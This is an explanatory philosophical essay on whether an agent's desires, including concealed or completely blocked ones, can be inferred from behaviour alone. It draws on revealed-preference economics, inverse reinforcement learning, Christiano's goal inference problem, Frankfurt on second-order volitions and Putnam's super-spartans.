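# Whether an agent's desires can be inferred from behaviour alone

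## The question and the terms needed to state it

People find out what others want mostly by watching and listening to them. Philosophers and economists have long asked whether that could ever be enough, and the question has more recently come up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, an animal or a robot. Its behaviour is everything it does and says. A desire is a state of wanting something, though philosophers dispute which features make a state a desire. If behaviour doesn't settle what an agent desires, an observer needs internal evidence, meaning measurements of the states that produce the behaviour. These could be measurements of a person's brain activity or of an artificial neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

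Suppose an accountant wants to leave accountancy but has never told anyone or applied for another job, and will retire from the same firm at 65. Her thirty years of turning up suggest contentment, if anything, and when friends ask about work, she says it's fine. If wanting to leave is a state she is in, her brain presumably differs in some way from that of a colleague who loves the job, and a good enough measurement might find the difference. But as one reader objected in a comment on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about having AI learn human values, anyone who looks inside a brain still needs to know how to interpret the data.

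People like her are common enough that researchers on employee turnover have a name for them, "reluctant stayers". *Reviewing Employee Turnover* (Hom, Mitchell and colleagues, 2012) separates whether employees want to stay from whether they feel the decision is theirs to make. Combining the two gives enthusiastic stayers, reluctant stayers, enthusiastic leavers and reluctant leavers. Payroll and resignation records don't distinguish the reluctant from the enthusiastic. Brooks Holtom, who studies reluctant stayers, told Georgetown University's *Office Hours* during the pandemic that high unemployment had left many people wanting to leave but feeling that they couldn't.

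### Four meanings of "behaviour alone"

The phrase "behaviour alone" can refer to at least four different bodies of evidence. An observer could discover the accountant's secret from only some of them.

The thinnest kind of behavioural evidence is a record of choices. Even a record of many different choices is weaker evidence than it looks, because people faced with the same options on different days often choose differently. Economists model this by giving each option a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and adding random noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that nothing about preferences can be inferred from choices without some assumption about the noise. Suppose that on six days out of ten a woman feels tea is better than coffee by 1 unit, and on the other four she feels coffee is better by 2. She picks tea 60% of the time, yet on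 average she values coffee more, by 0.2 units. An observer who only counted her choices would wrongly conclude that she prefers tea.

Speech helps a great deal when people are willing to talk. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI on human feedback, gives the example that telling a machine you want coffee every morning at 8am is much easier than making yourself coffee at 8am for several days while it watches. Speech can also reveal preferences between options the speaker has never faced. The accountant's friends would learn more from one honest sentence than from her thirty years of attendance. But she doesn't say it, and what she does say is misleading, so an observer who trusts her words ends up worse off than one who heard none.

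Then there are the signs people give without meaning to, such as hesitation. People tend to decide quickly when they value two options very differently and slowly when the options are close. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to repair the tea-and-coffee problem. In the made-up case the coffee days are the strongly felt ones, so the woman should choose coffee fast. If a stopwatch shows that her coffee choices are the slow ones, the made-up case can't be right, and she does prefer tea. Formally, let $p$ be the probability that someone chooses $x$ over $y$, with $p$ above one half, and let $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ be the shares of the $x$-choices and of the $y$-choices that the person makes within time $t$. If

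$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

then the person values $x$ at least as much as $y$, whatever shape the noise has. With $p$ at 0.6 the fraction is 1.5, so the coffee choices may even run a little faster than the tea choices without upsetting the conclusion. What the result does need is the link between strong preference and speed.

Response times can also rank options that a person has never chosen between directly. A graduate who hesitates before choosing accountancy over teaching, but picks accountancy over sales at once, probably likes teaching better than sales. For noisy choices, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove a version of this that holds if the noise is symmetric. Response times must then be compared at a particular percentile, which depends on how often the person chose the option, rather than by their average. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies the same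 regularity to training AI systems on human judgements, using response times as a signal of preference strength.

Gardner, Van Iddekinge and Hom (2016), in *If You've Got Leavin' on Your Mind*, asked whether employees "leak" their wish to quit. They collected 931 descriptions of how people behave before resigning, reduced these to 13 cues, and had the managers of American funeral homes rate one subordinate each. The cues include losing enthusiasm for the organisation's mission and being less willing than usual to commit to long-term timelines. Leaving a résumé on the office printer was excluded because it happens too rarely. Thirteen months later, 17 of 193 employees had quit, and the ratings correlated with quitting at 0.31. The cues were informative, since they still predicted quitting after the researchers allowed for age, tenure, job performance and the manager's own guess about who would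 go. But a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

The study, however, checks the cues against resignations. The accountant never resigns, so she would be among the 176 who stayed, and if her manager had noticed her flagging enthusiasm, that would count as a false alarm. Gardner and colleagues remark that employees who want to quit but can't may show the same behaviours, but their data can't confirm this because nobody asked the employees what they wanted.

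An agent's policy is the complete rule for what it would do or say after every possible sequence of observations. It is the richest kind of behavioural evidence, but no observer will ever have all of it. According to *What is ambitious value learning?*, an observer with the whole policy would know what a person would do in any simulated environment, however elaborate, including one with fake memories of their life so far. The accountant's policy therefore covers whether she would resign the morning after winning the lottery, and what she would tell a stranger on a night train whom she'll never see again. Neither situation happens to her, so no record of her actual life shows what she would do.

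A reader of the post objected that someone with different life experiences ends up a different person with different values. If so, some entries in the accountant's policy describe people she might have become and reveal little about what she wants now. One proposed fix is to start from the present person, with her real memories, and vary only what happens next. That seems sensible, and the lottery and night train cases would both still count.

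### Concealed, blocked, or not there at all

In the life she actually leads, the accountant never acts on her wish or mentions it. Her story so far leaves out how she would behave in other circumstances, which also matters.

If she would resign after a lottery win, or admit on the train that she wants to leave, her desire is *concealed*. She hides it in some circumstances but would reveal it or act on it in others, so an observer who misses it has looked in too few circumstances. Her desire is *blocked* if no circumstance would bring it out. She would stay even with ten million in the bank, and under any questioning she would deny wanting to leave, taking exactly as long to answer as someone telling the truth. Her policy, meaning what she would do and say in every circumstance, is then the same as it would be without the desire. Whether blocked desires exist is open to dispute, but if they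 do, an observer couldn't infer them even from the complete policy.

A concealed desire and a blocked one are easy to confuse in practice, because an ordinary record of choices looks the same in both cases. Better questions, anonymity or different incentives might reveal a concealed desire, but only internal evidence could reveal a blocked one.

Both cases assume that the accountant wants to leave, but her desire may not be that settled. She might be inclined to leave on Mondays and to stay on Fridays, and her answer might change with the wording of the question. There may then be no fact about whether, all things considered, she wants to leave accountancy. If there isn't, an observer who can't find the answer hasn't missed anything, and a brain scan wouldn't reveal one either.

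This worry also applies to whole systems of values. *The Specification Trap* (2025) discusses the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them against each other. If Berlin is right, the "true utility function" that some AI designs try to estimate does not exist, and it is a mistake to treat it as merely unknown. The discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?* includes the reply that if every possible course of action is ranked from best to worst, some utility function will fit the top of the ranking. Another reader answered that this leaves "best" unexplained, because the word presupposes a standard that nobody can spell out. The reply shows that a utility function is easy to find once a ranking exists, but not that people already have such a ranking for an observer to infer.

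### Why alignment researchers ask

This question bears on a concrete plan in AI alignment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell argues that engineers can't keep building machines that pursue fixed objectives, because people can seldom write down what they want completely and correctly. He proposes instead a machine that starts out uncertain about human preferences and aims only to satisfy them. Its "ultimate source of information" about those preferences is human behaviour. Russell makes this precise with *assistance games*, in which a robot must maximise payoffs that only the human knows. The robot updates its guesses as it watches the human, who knows it is there and can try to teach it. If people have blocked desires, a machine built on this plan will never learn of them.

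A *reward function* represents an agent's desires formally by assigning a number to each state and action, measuring how good that is for the agent. A *planner* is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's errors and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as $p(R) = \pi$, meaning that planner $p$ applied to reward function $R$ yields policy $\pi$. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer $R$ from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour that scores well on it.

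Inferring a reward function from behaviour requires a guess about the planner. The accountant may value staying most and plan perfectly, or she may value leaving most but greatly overestimate the risk of change. Either would explain her thirty years at the desk, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the ambiguity remains even for an observer who knows the full policy. The usual response is to assume that people choose well apart from random slips, for instance that the probability of an action $a$ is proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action more reliably.

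Real people don't fit that formula. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that the relationship between human preferences and human behaviour is practically impossible to capture fully in any simple model, so whatever planner the researcher assumes will be wrong to some degree. People are also often still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer watching someone who is still learning, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. How much the observer can learn about the person's desires depends heavily on what they assume about the person's mistakes. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero over time, they can work out which option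 is best for the learner, but no method guarantees an accurate estimate of how much the learner values the other options. If the observer makes the stronger assumption that the learner's choices settle into the exponential formula above, they can recover the reward function increasingly well, up to an arbitrary constant, just by counting how often the learner picks each option.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explored this question with a thought experiment. He considers a plan in which an AI observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and then tries to make the world better by those preferences. To remove every practical obstacle, he assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and the person's whole policy, given as a lookup table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable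 approximation to what that human wants". This is the *easy goal inference problem*, which Christiano thinks remains wide open.

The table already predicts the person perfectly, but a perfect prediction only supports perfect imitation. An AI that imitated the accountant would go to the office for thirty years. To help her, it has to do better than she does by her own standards, which means deciding which of her actions express what she wants and which are errors. Nothing in the table marks an entry as an error, and the normal way to improve a model, making its predictions more accurate, can't help because they are already perfect. Christiano grants that simple error models do well enough in narrow tasks where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. They probably won't do for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a messy combination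 of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so a principled answer to what the brain is optimising might well be "reproductive success", which doesn't tell us what the person wants. Cognitive scientists might even conclude that the question "wasn't well defined", which raises the worry about missing facts again.

One way around this is to treat what people say about how they want their lives to go as free of error, and everything else they do as possibly mistaken. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes this as a better error model than most, but it is still an assumption that somebody has to supply, and people can be wrong about their own lives. The accountant, for example, might wrongly say that she wants hers to stay as it is.

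Researchers now ask the same question about AI models. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the models' stated preferences often diverge from what they do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 language models carry out the tasks the models chose. They defined a preference as a disposition to choose, which let them leave aside whether the models are conscious or feel anything.

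## The argument that blocked desires leave no trace in behaviour

Christiano imagines giving an observer a person's whole policy and asking what the person wants. One reader of the essay objected in a comment that the policy may not contain the answer, because an agent can have "loose wires" between the part that desires and the part that acts. In the reader's extreme case, an agent A wants both X and Y but sits inside a second agent, B, which is stupid and feels nothing. B carries out the actions by which A would maximise X and ignores the ones by which A would maximise Y. An observer sees only B's behaviour, so they could not learn about Y even by putting the pair into every situation anyone can devise.

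Human beings, the reader suggested, could be like that. They have filters that stop them from acting on certain desires or even talking about them, and behind the filters lie "private desires" that an observer could learn from the structure of the brain but not from the policy. The argument has five premises:

1. A state can be a desire even if it never affects what the agent does or says.
2. People have filters that block some of their desires completely.
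3. A completely blocked desire leaves the policy exactly as it would be without that desire.
4. The person's brain still contains the desire, in a form that an observer could in principle detect.
5. The desire matters to what is good for the person.

If all five are true, an observer who knows only the policy is missing something relevant to the person's good, and could find it by looking inside the person.

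Premise 3 needs no evidence, because it only spells out what "completely blocked" means. Write $\pi(a \mid h)$ for the probability that the agent does or says $a$ after the sequence of observations $h$. Then Y is completely blocked if

$$\pi_{\text{with } Y}(a \mid h) = \pi_{\text{without } Y}(a \mid h) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } h.$$

According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), behavioural and mechanistic approaches to goals both begin by treating the agent as one node in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The loose-wires argument can be drawn inside that node, with an arrow from Y to some features of the brain but none from Y to action.

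The equation compares one person with and without the desire. Across different people, behaviour could still be evidence of a blocked desire if the two had a common cause. Suppose that growing up with anxious parents makes people both punctual and secretly averse to office work. Punctuality would then be evidence of the aversion, even though the aversion never makes anyone late. But nobody could discover this connection by watching people, since the aversion never affects what they do. Someone would first have to find the aversion by looking inside enough people's heads before an observer could infer it from punctuality.

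The dispute is about the other four premises. Premise 1 is false on any theory that defines a desire partly by its tendency to make people act. Whether the rest are true depends on what human brains are like and on what makes a life go well.

### Whether anyone has a complete filter

Blocking a desire completely is harder than the story of A and B suggests. Suppose X is coffee and Y is the company of a particular colleague. Two cafés are equally far away and sell the same coffee at the same price, and the colleague goes to one of them. Walking to either café maximises X, so B lets A choose, and A walks to the one with the colleague, which means Y has affected behaviour. To prevent this, B would have to settle every tie itself, by tossing a coin or following a fixed rule. B would also have to do something else whenever it blocked A from pursuing Y, because the pair would otherwise stand idle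 at moments that revealed the desire.

A human filter would need to be just as thorough. The accountant's filter would have to work even when she is drunk or feverish, and if the suppressed wish makes her tired, the tiredness must not slow her typing.

A desire that always loses to a stronger one can still show in the agent's policy. Someone who gets up for work each morning but would like to stay in bed has such a desire, and it shows in their policy because they would stay in bed on a day without work.

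Everyday experience supports complete filters less than it seems to. Many people hide a desire for decades and then tell someone, or act on it when a parent dies. These cases show that filters exist, but in each one the desire eventually showed in behaviour, so it had only been concealed. A complete filter would leave no such cases to report, so anyone who believes in complete filters has to extrapolate from very strong ones.

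This difficulty doesn't arise in software. A program can work out how well each option would serve Y, store the result and never use it. Programmers call this dead code, and compilers routinely remove it because the output is the same without it. Evolution might likewise remove a desire that is blocked in everybody, since natural selection can't favour a desire for its effects on behaviour if it has none. But a desire that is useful to most people would survive, and one person could still learn in childhood to shut it off. If people do have desires that don't affect their behaviour, these are most likely ordinary desires, such as for sex, rest or a different job, that particular people have shut off.

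The loose-wires reader also had a broader reason for doubting that the policy is enough. Another participant asked whether a full solution to Christiano's problem would still miss some part of people's values. The reader said yes, because a creature that behaves exactly like the reader needn't have the same inner experiences, and some of the differences might affect what is valuable. This argument doesn't depend on filters, so someone who thinks every human filter lets some trace of a desire through could still accept it. But it shifts the question from what an agent wants to what it feels.

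The other participant replied by comparing the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, where many reward functions typically make the same behaviour optimal. The comparison is close, but the enclosed agent's behaviour isn't optimal for an agent that wants both X and Y, because B makes it pass up every chance of getting Y. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, B is part of the planner. Given a reward function containing both X and Y, a planner that ignores Y produces the same policy as a faultless planner given X alone.

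### Whether the brain still contains the desire

According to premise 4, a blocked desire remains in the brain even though it doesn't affect behaviour. That is true if the filter acts between the desire and the muscles, but a filter that acts earlier may stop the desire from forming. When Aesop's fox can't reach the grapes, he decides that they are sour. If he really stops wanting them, a brain scan won't show the desire. Likewise, a woman who grew up knowing that she couldn't have a career in music may never have come to want one. Her friends may be right that she would have loved it, but that wouldn't mean she has a blocked desire for it.

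The comments under Christiano's essay contain a better argument for looking inside the agent. Christiano supplies the policy as a lookup table, and one commenter doubted that a giant table reproducing their behaviour would have their experiences. Presumably it wouldn't have their desires either. If so, two systems can have identical policies even though only one has desires.

Most differences between brains have nothing to do with desire. Two cashiers who always give the right change may subtract by different methods, and a brain scan that distinguished them would show only a difference in how they do arithmetic. One commenter doubted that anyone could identify a real goal by inspecting a brain without also intervening in it to see what changes.

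Without some internal test, blocked desires are far too easy to attribute. The outputs of an image classifier that can only answer "cat" or "not cat" are compatible with a completely blocked desire to travel. Nobody believes the classifier has this desire, but the reason has to come from what is inside the classifier or from a theory of what desires are. So an observer who accepts premise 1 needs premise 4 even to rule desires out.

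### When the filter leaks

The loose-wires reader also made a weaker claim, that even if blocked desires sometimes show in behaviour, an observer with limited time should look at more than the policy. This is much more plausible, since it requires only the kind of filters people certainly have. It can also be quantified.

Suppose the accountant would really like to make furniture. Two equally pleasant routes lead from her office to the sandwich shop, and one passes a furniture workshop. Without the desire, she would take each route half the time. Her filter doesn't quite block the desire, so she walks past the workshop 60% of the time. An observer who counts her walks wants to know how many it takes to notice the difference.

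The observer needs a rule for when the count is too lopsided to be chance. A common choice is a one-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty if she has no leaning towards the workshop. The observer also wants an 80% chance of noticing the leaning if it exists. For a true frequency $p$, the number of walks required is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

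A normally distributed quantity is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average 5% of the time, and less than 0.842 standard deviations above it 80% of the time. With $p = 0.6$, the numerator is $0.8225 + 0.4125 = 1.235$. Dividing by 0.1 gives 12.35, which squared is about 153 walks. If at least 87 of the 153 go past the workshop, the observer concludes that something is drawing her there. At 230 working days a year, the walks take eight months.

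With a leak of one percentage point, $p$ is 0.51. The top of the fraction barely changes, to 1.243, but the bottom shrinks to 0.01, so the answer is about 15,500 walks, which would take 67 years of lunches.

These figures assume the observer already knew that she would otherwise split her walks evenly. In practice the observer would have to measure that too, perhaps by counting her walks before and after the workshop opened. Comparing measured frequencies of 50% and 60% takes about 305 walks in each period, or four times the earlier figure in total. Detecting a one-point leak takes about 62,000 walks across both periods. But an uneven count shows only that something, possibly the shade, favours the route.

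Her tastes would also have to stay the same the whole time. They might over eight months, but over 67 years she would retire, move house and quite possibly lose interest in furniture.

The number of observations required grows with the inverse square of the leak, so an observer who finds a situation in which the desire shifts her choices by ten points rather than one needs only a hundredth of the data. Inferring the desire from her policy is slow mainly for an observer who has to wait for situations to arise and can't pick the revealing ones.

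None of this applies to Christiano's own version of the problem, where the observer has the whole policy and doesn't need to sample it. The table would list the probability as 0.51, and the observer could freely compare that entry with any other. The weaker claim matters for real machines, which will see only a small part of what a person does and have limited time to interpret it.

Brain evidence is not necessarily faster than behavioural evidence. Suppose a scanner gives a yes-or-no reading that comes out "yes" 60% of the time when the accountant has the desire and 50% of the time when she doesn't. If its errors are independent, the observer needs about 153 readings, the same number as with the walks. The scanner is faster than watching her at lunch only if each reading is more informative than each lunch, or if readings are quicker to collect.

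### Whether the desire is a pretence

If an observer does find a suppressed desire, then by premise 5 it matters to the person's good. One familiar theory of well-being, the subjective account, seems to guarantee this. Thoma (2020) describes it as the view that attitudes such as a person's preferences, desires, plans or commitments are the standard of what is good for that person, and this description doesn't exclude desires the person hides.

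The sceptical commenter wasn't persuaded. They imagined an agent that says it wants Y when asked but never acts on it, and wondered why anyone should treat Y as a real goal to pursue rather than a "false pretense". They cited *The Elephant in the Brain* (2017), in which the writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson argue that people's professed motives are often not the ones that drive them. Tyler Cowen, interviewing Hanson for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)* (2018), summarised this message in slogans such as "politics is not about policy".

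One of Hanson's examples, as described on the 80,000 Hours podcast, is a group of physicians treating a king. Hanson suspects that, whatever they believed about their medicine, they also needed to be seen doing everything possible, so that nobody could accuse them of negligence if the king died. He thinks the wish to be seen to care also explains much of what is perverse about modern medicine.

Hanson applies the same suspicion when giving advice. He calls his normative view "dealism", which Econlib (2012) summarises as taking people as they are and helping them reach deals that benefit everyone involved. Econlib also quotes a creed in which Hanson promises to accept clients' wants without preaching, but adds, "When actions conflict with words, I mostly infer wants from actions." If a client has talked for twenty years about writing a novel but has never written a page, Hanson would probably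 not count writing one among the client's wants. He would have even less reason to count a completely blocked desire, because it can never change which deals a client accepts.

Simler and Hanson's cases are hard to use against the loose-wires argument because they have the opposite structure. In the loose-wires case, the hidden desire explains none of the agent's behaviour. In Simler and Hanson's cases, the motives people advertise are idle and the hidden ones drive behaviour, which is how Simler and Hanson can find them at all. According to a passage in Nat Eliason's reading notes on the book, hidden agendas explain "a surprising amount of our behavior—often a majority".

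A pretence also needs an audience. The commenter imagined an agent that announces its desire for Y, but an agent with a blocked desire never voices it. She might still be deceiving herself, but Simler and Hanson think self-deception is useful because it helps people hide ugly motives from others. A flattering motive that never showed in words or actions would impress nobody. The desires people try hardest to deny are also seldom flattering, and the accountant gains no credit with anyone for secretly wanting to leave.

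So the commenter's suspicion is reasonable when the agent boasts of Y, but has little to do with a Y that the agent denies. Anyone who dismisses professed motives in favour of "real" ones must also decide where to stop. The philosopher Agnes Callard gives the example of sexual desire in *Hidden Motives*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast she hosts with Hanson. People who desire someone sexually think that they want sex. A sufficiently cynical observer would call this naive and say that what they want "in some sense" is children. But as Callard observes, it doesn't seem that way to many people much of the time, and couples who use contraception would be surprised to learn that they had been thwarting their own wishes. Sexual desire may exist because it leads to children, even if children aren't what the people who feel it want.

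### Desires that people disown

A more serious reason to doubt that a suppressed desire counts is that the person may have suppressed it on purpose. In his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition. By forming it, the addict makes the desire to abstain more truly his own and distances himself from the craving.

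Another of Frankfurt's characters fits the loose-wires case. A physician who treats addicts would like to feel a craving for the drug, to understand what patients go through, but doesn't want the craving ever to lead to taking it. An assistant who detected the craving and supplied the drug would badly misunderstand what the physician wanted.

Frankfurt was writing about free will rather than well-being, but his cases show that a filter can express what someone wants as much as the desire it blocks. A recovering gambler may have spent years learning not to act on the urge to bet. If that urge survives in the brain, it's hard to see why a machine that found it should arrange a gambling trip for them.

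The loose-wires reader answered the sceptic that people can be reluctant to reveal some of their desires, by word or deed, for instance out of fear. A gay man who lives in a country that imprisons people for homosexuality may hide what he wants from everybody, though he doesn't object to the desire itself and would act on it if he safely could. Frankfurt's test rightly counts this man's desire and not the gambler's, because only this man identifies with his desire.

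Shame is a harder case. Suppose another gay man believes his desire is vile because the church he grew up in taught him so. He disowns it as sincerely as the gambler disowns the urge to bet, so by Frankfurt's test the two desires have the same standing. Many people would say that he, unlike the gambler, is mistaken to disown his desire. To say so, they need a standard other than his present attitudes, such as what he would think of the desire if he had never heard that teaching. But with a different childhood he might also have different values generally, so it isn't obvious that what he would have thought should have authority over him now.

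An observer must therefore detect a suppressed desire and also find out what the person thinks of it, and why. Behaviour helps a little, since a man can say that anyone with a gambling urge ought to resist it without revealing that he has one. But he can't say how he feels about his own urge without admitting to it. If the urge is completely blocked, he can't express that attitude either, and the observer would have to infer both from his brain.

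Premise 5 is therefore too broad as stated. Some suppressed desires, like the frightened man's, plausibly matter to a person's good, while others, like the gambler's, plausibly don't. Showing that a desire exists and that something blocks it doesn't establish whether it matters to the person's good.

### Learning a desire and serving it

Even when a desire matters, perhaps nobody else should act on it. The frightened man could end up in prison if a machine built to help him began arranging introductions. A record of what he wants endangers him even if the machine does nothing with it.

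Knowing a motive also doesn't settle what to do about it. Simler and Hanson accept that students will go on showing off at school and suggest steering them from Latin towards something useful, such as managing their own money. This would serve the students' motive without giving them whatever they would have chosen. But it sits awkwardly with Hanson's creed, which promises to accept clients' wants as they are. Econlib sees a major conflict between that promise and his long campaign against the money people spend on medical care to show that they care about each other. If families want to show that they care, and their actions prove it, an adviser who takes wants as given has no obvious grounds to object. One way out would be for all families to agree to cut back at once, so that none looked heartless by comparison.

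Respect for what a person wants can even count against acting on what a scan of her brain shows. Thoma describes an ideal of "anti-paternalist" welfare measurement, on which economists should override a person's own views about what she wants only so far as this serves other people's interests. Philosophers of economics have sometimes traced this ideal to the subjective account of well-being, but the two diverge in the accountant's case. On the subjective account, her desire to leave is one of the attitudes that determine what is good for her, but she says she wants to stay. A machine that acted on the scan would override her stated view for her own sake, which the ideal rules out.

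The machine would also have to know how much she wants to leave. People ordinarily show how strongly they want something by what they give up for it, such as a fifth of their salary for shorter hours. No one gives up anything for a completely blocked desire, so her behaviour doesn't show whether she longs to leave or is only mildly in favour, or how much of her pension she would give up to do so.

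Suppose the machine overcame these obstacles and arranged for her to leave. If the desire is completely blocked, her behaviour afterwards wouldn't show that it had been satisfied, because her policy covers what she would do after leaving and is the same with or without the desire. She wouldn't look more relieved, or thank anyone more warmly, than a colleague who had never wanted to go. On the subjective account she might still be better off, because she got something she wanted. If only feelings count, the benefit would have to be a feeling that, like the desire, she never shows.

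It is far easier for a machine to satisfy a concealed desire than a completely blocked one while respecting the person's decisions. If the machine suspects that a woman secretly wants to make furniture, it can mention an evening class and let her decide. If her desire is completely blocked, the offer is useless, because she would turn it down exactly as often as someone who had never wanted to make furniture. Unless she happened to accept for some other reason, the machine could satisfy the desire only by overriding her refusal.

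## Whether a state that never affects action can be a desire

The accountant's blocked wish to leave counts as a desire only if a state can be a desire without ever affecting what the agent does or says, which is premise 1 of the loose-wires argument. Whether this premise is true depends on what makes a state a desire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea, so she tends to make some, enjoys the thought of it and finds her mind going back to it. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies she could lose while still wanting tea.

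### Desire as a disposition to act

On the most widely held theory, whether an agent has a desire depends on its tendency to act. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". People can want things they aren't currently trying to get, so this can't be taken literally. Someone can crave a mango, for example, and not be willing to go out for one. The usual theory therefore appeals to dispositions, which are tendencies that a thing can have without showing them. In the version that the philosopher Michael Smith defends, an agent desires a state of affairs $p$ if and only if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring $p$ about.

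The best argument for the theory is that people mostly use the idea of desire to explain what someone did, and the theory fits that use. When one mango-lover goes to the fridge and another rings a friend, the theory explains how the same desire, combined with different beliefs, produced both actions. If someone had no tendency to get a thing even when getting it was easy and conflicted with nothing else they wanted, it would be natural to doubt that they wanted it.

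Some dispositions that satisfy the definition don't look like desires. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault, and whose nerves make her serve that way. She is disposed to do what she thinks will cause a double fault, but doesn't want one. Warren Quinn imagines a man who turns on any radio he sees switched off, although he has no interest in hearing anything. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, argues that this man has no desire to turn on radios, because wanting something for its own sake gives a person some reason to pursue it, and he has no reason to turn them on.

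The theory also seems to leave out some real desires. People can apparently want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in their favour whatever they do. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, adds the example of a man whose friend has a theory about a strange substance on a distant planet. The man cares about his friend, so he wants the theory to be true, and therefore wants the planet to be a certain way, but he is not disposed to do anything about the planet.

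Someone could reply that a person who never acts on a desire would do so if he believed he could make a difference. Milligan thinks this makes dispositions too easy to attribute. Gandhi would presumably have tried to commit murder if he had come to believe that murder was desirable, but nobody concludes that he was disposed to murder. So Milligan excludes new beliefs about what is desirable, or about which acts would bring it about, from the conditions that trigger a disposition. The exclusion of new beliefs about means is harder to accept. A thirsty man who learns that there is beer in the fridge will go to the fridge, and it would be odd to say that he wasn't disposed to get himself a drink before he learned this.

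Whichever side of that argument is right, the distant planet is a poor example of a *blocked* desire. The man can tell his friend, "I hope you're right", and speech is behaviour, so an observer who knew his policy would find the hope in it.

The accountant knows that a letter of resignation would free her, but she would not write one in any circumstances, so she seems to lack the disposition that Smith's theory requires. In a variant of the theory, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold that a desire is a state whose *function* is to produce action, whether or not it disposes the agent to act. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and a blocked desire could likewise be a desire that does not perform its function.

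### Pain that never shows

The best-known argument for separating mental states from behaviour is about pain. Logical behaviourists held that all talk about mental events could be translated into talk of actual or possible behaviour. They later retreated to the weaker claim that the meaning of words like "pain" guarantees some link to behaviour, for instance that people in pain normally wince. Hilary Putnam rejected this claim too in *Brains and Behavior* (1965). He compared pain to polio, which doctors once recognised only by its symptoms. Even then, a doctor could say that a patient with every textbook symptom might not have polio, because the word stood for whatever normally caused the symptoms. Putnam thought that pain was likewise a cause of wincing and groaning, rather than something made up of them.

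Putnam then imagined a community of "super-spartans", who for ideological reasons have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. In agony they don't flinch or sweat, and if they mention the pain they do so in a pleasant voice. *Some objections to behaviorism* (Speaks, 2006) lists three links that a behaviourist could still appeal to: what the super-spartans say, how their untrained children behave, and what causes their pain. Putnam removed all three. He imagined children born with the adults' beliefs and self-control, and creatures that feel pain only in a magnetic field that does them no detectable damage. Finally he imagined the X-worlders, who have been super-spartans for so long that they no longer speak of pain and pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder might think that he will scream if this goes on for another minute, and then remember that screaming would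 disgrace his family.

If this story is coherent, then someone's being in pain doesn't entail any statement about how they behave, even one qualified by "normally". Speaks asks his students why an imaginary case should show anything about real people. It matters because behaviourists claimed a necessary connection between pain and behaviour, and one coherent exception would refute that claim. The story doesn't show that anyone's pain actually has no effect on behaviour.

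A behaviourist might object that nobody could distinguish the X-worlders from people who feel no pain. Putnam agrees that watching them would not be enough, but replies that scientists could examine their brains. Finding the electrical spikes that accompany pain in ordinary humans would prove little, he says, because X-worlders may not be ordinary humans and a spike could have almost any cause. So he imagines that scientists discover "V-waves" coming from human brains and find a simple code that turns them into English sentences matching what people are thinking. When the scientists apply the same code to the X-worlders' V-waves, they get coherent complaints about pain.

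It would be absurd to attribute that to chance. Putnam compares the inference to the discovery of cadmium in the sun, which astronomers accept from lines in the spectrum of sunlight although no one has heated cadmium there. The conclusion could still be overturned if scientists discovered further "W-waves", found only in X-worlders, that decoded into gloating about how well the V-waves were fooling everyone. But Putnam's imaginary evidence is extremely good, since it amounts to a transcript of the X-worlders' thoughts. He concedes that the behaviourist's objection would stand if scientists had only the spikes.

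The X-worlders' pain also seems to be concealed rather than blocked. Putnam describes a super-spartan who converts to our way of life, starts to show pain normally, and reports that it is no more intense than before. If an X-worlder could convert, his policy would include groaning after he converted. For the pain to be completely blocked, Putnam would have to add that nothing the X-worlder could ever see or hear would convert him.

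Max Hocutt's reply to Putnam, in *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, makes this addition crucial. According to Hocutt, few behaviourists ever claimed that everyone in a given mental state behaves in the same obvious way. They claimed only that being in one state rather than another makes "a discoverable difference" to how a person is disposed to behave. Spartans needn't moan, as long as they behave differently when in pain than when not. X-worlders who could convert meet this condition, but those who couldn't may not. Hocutt's behaviourism therefore allows for states that people conceal, but not for states that are blocked from affecting behaviour. This defence of behaviourism concedes a lot, because polio also makes a discoverable difference to patients, and nobody infers from this that polio is nothing more than its symptoms.

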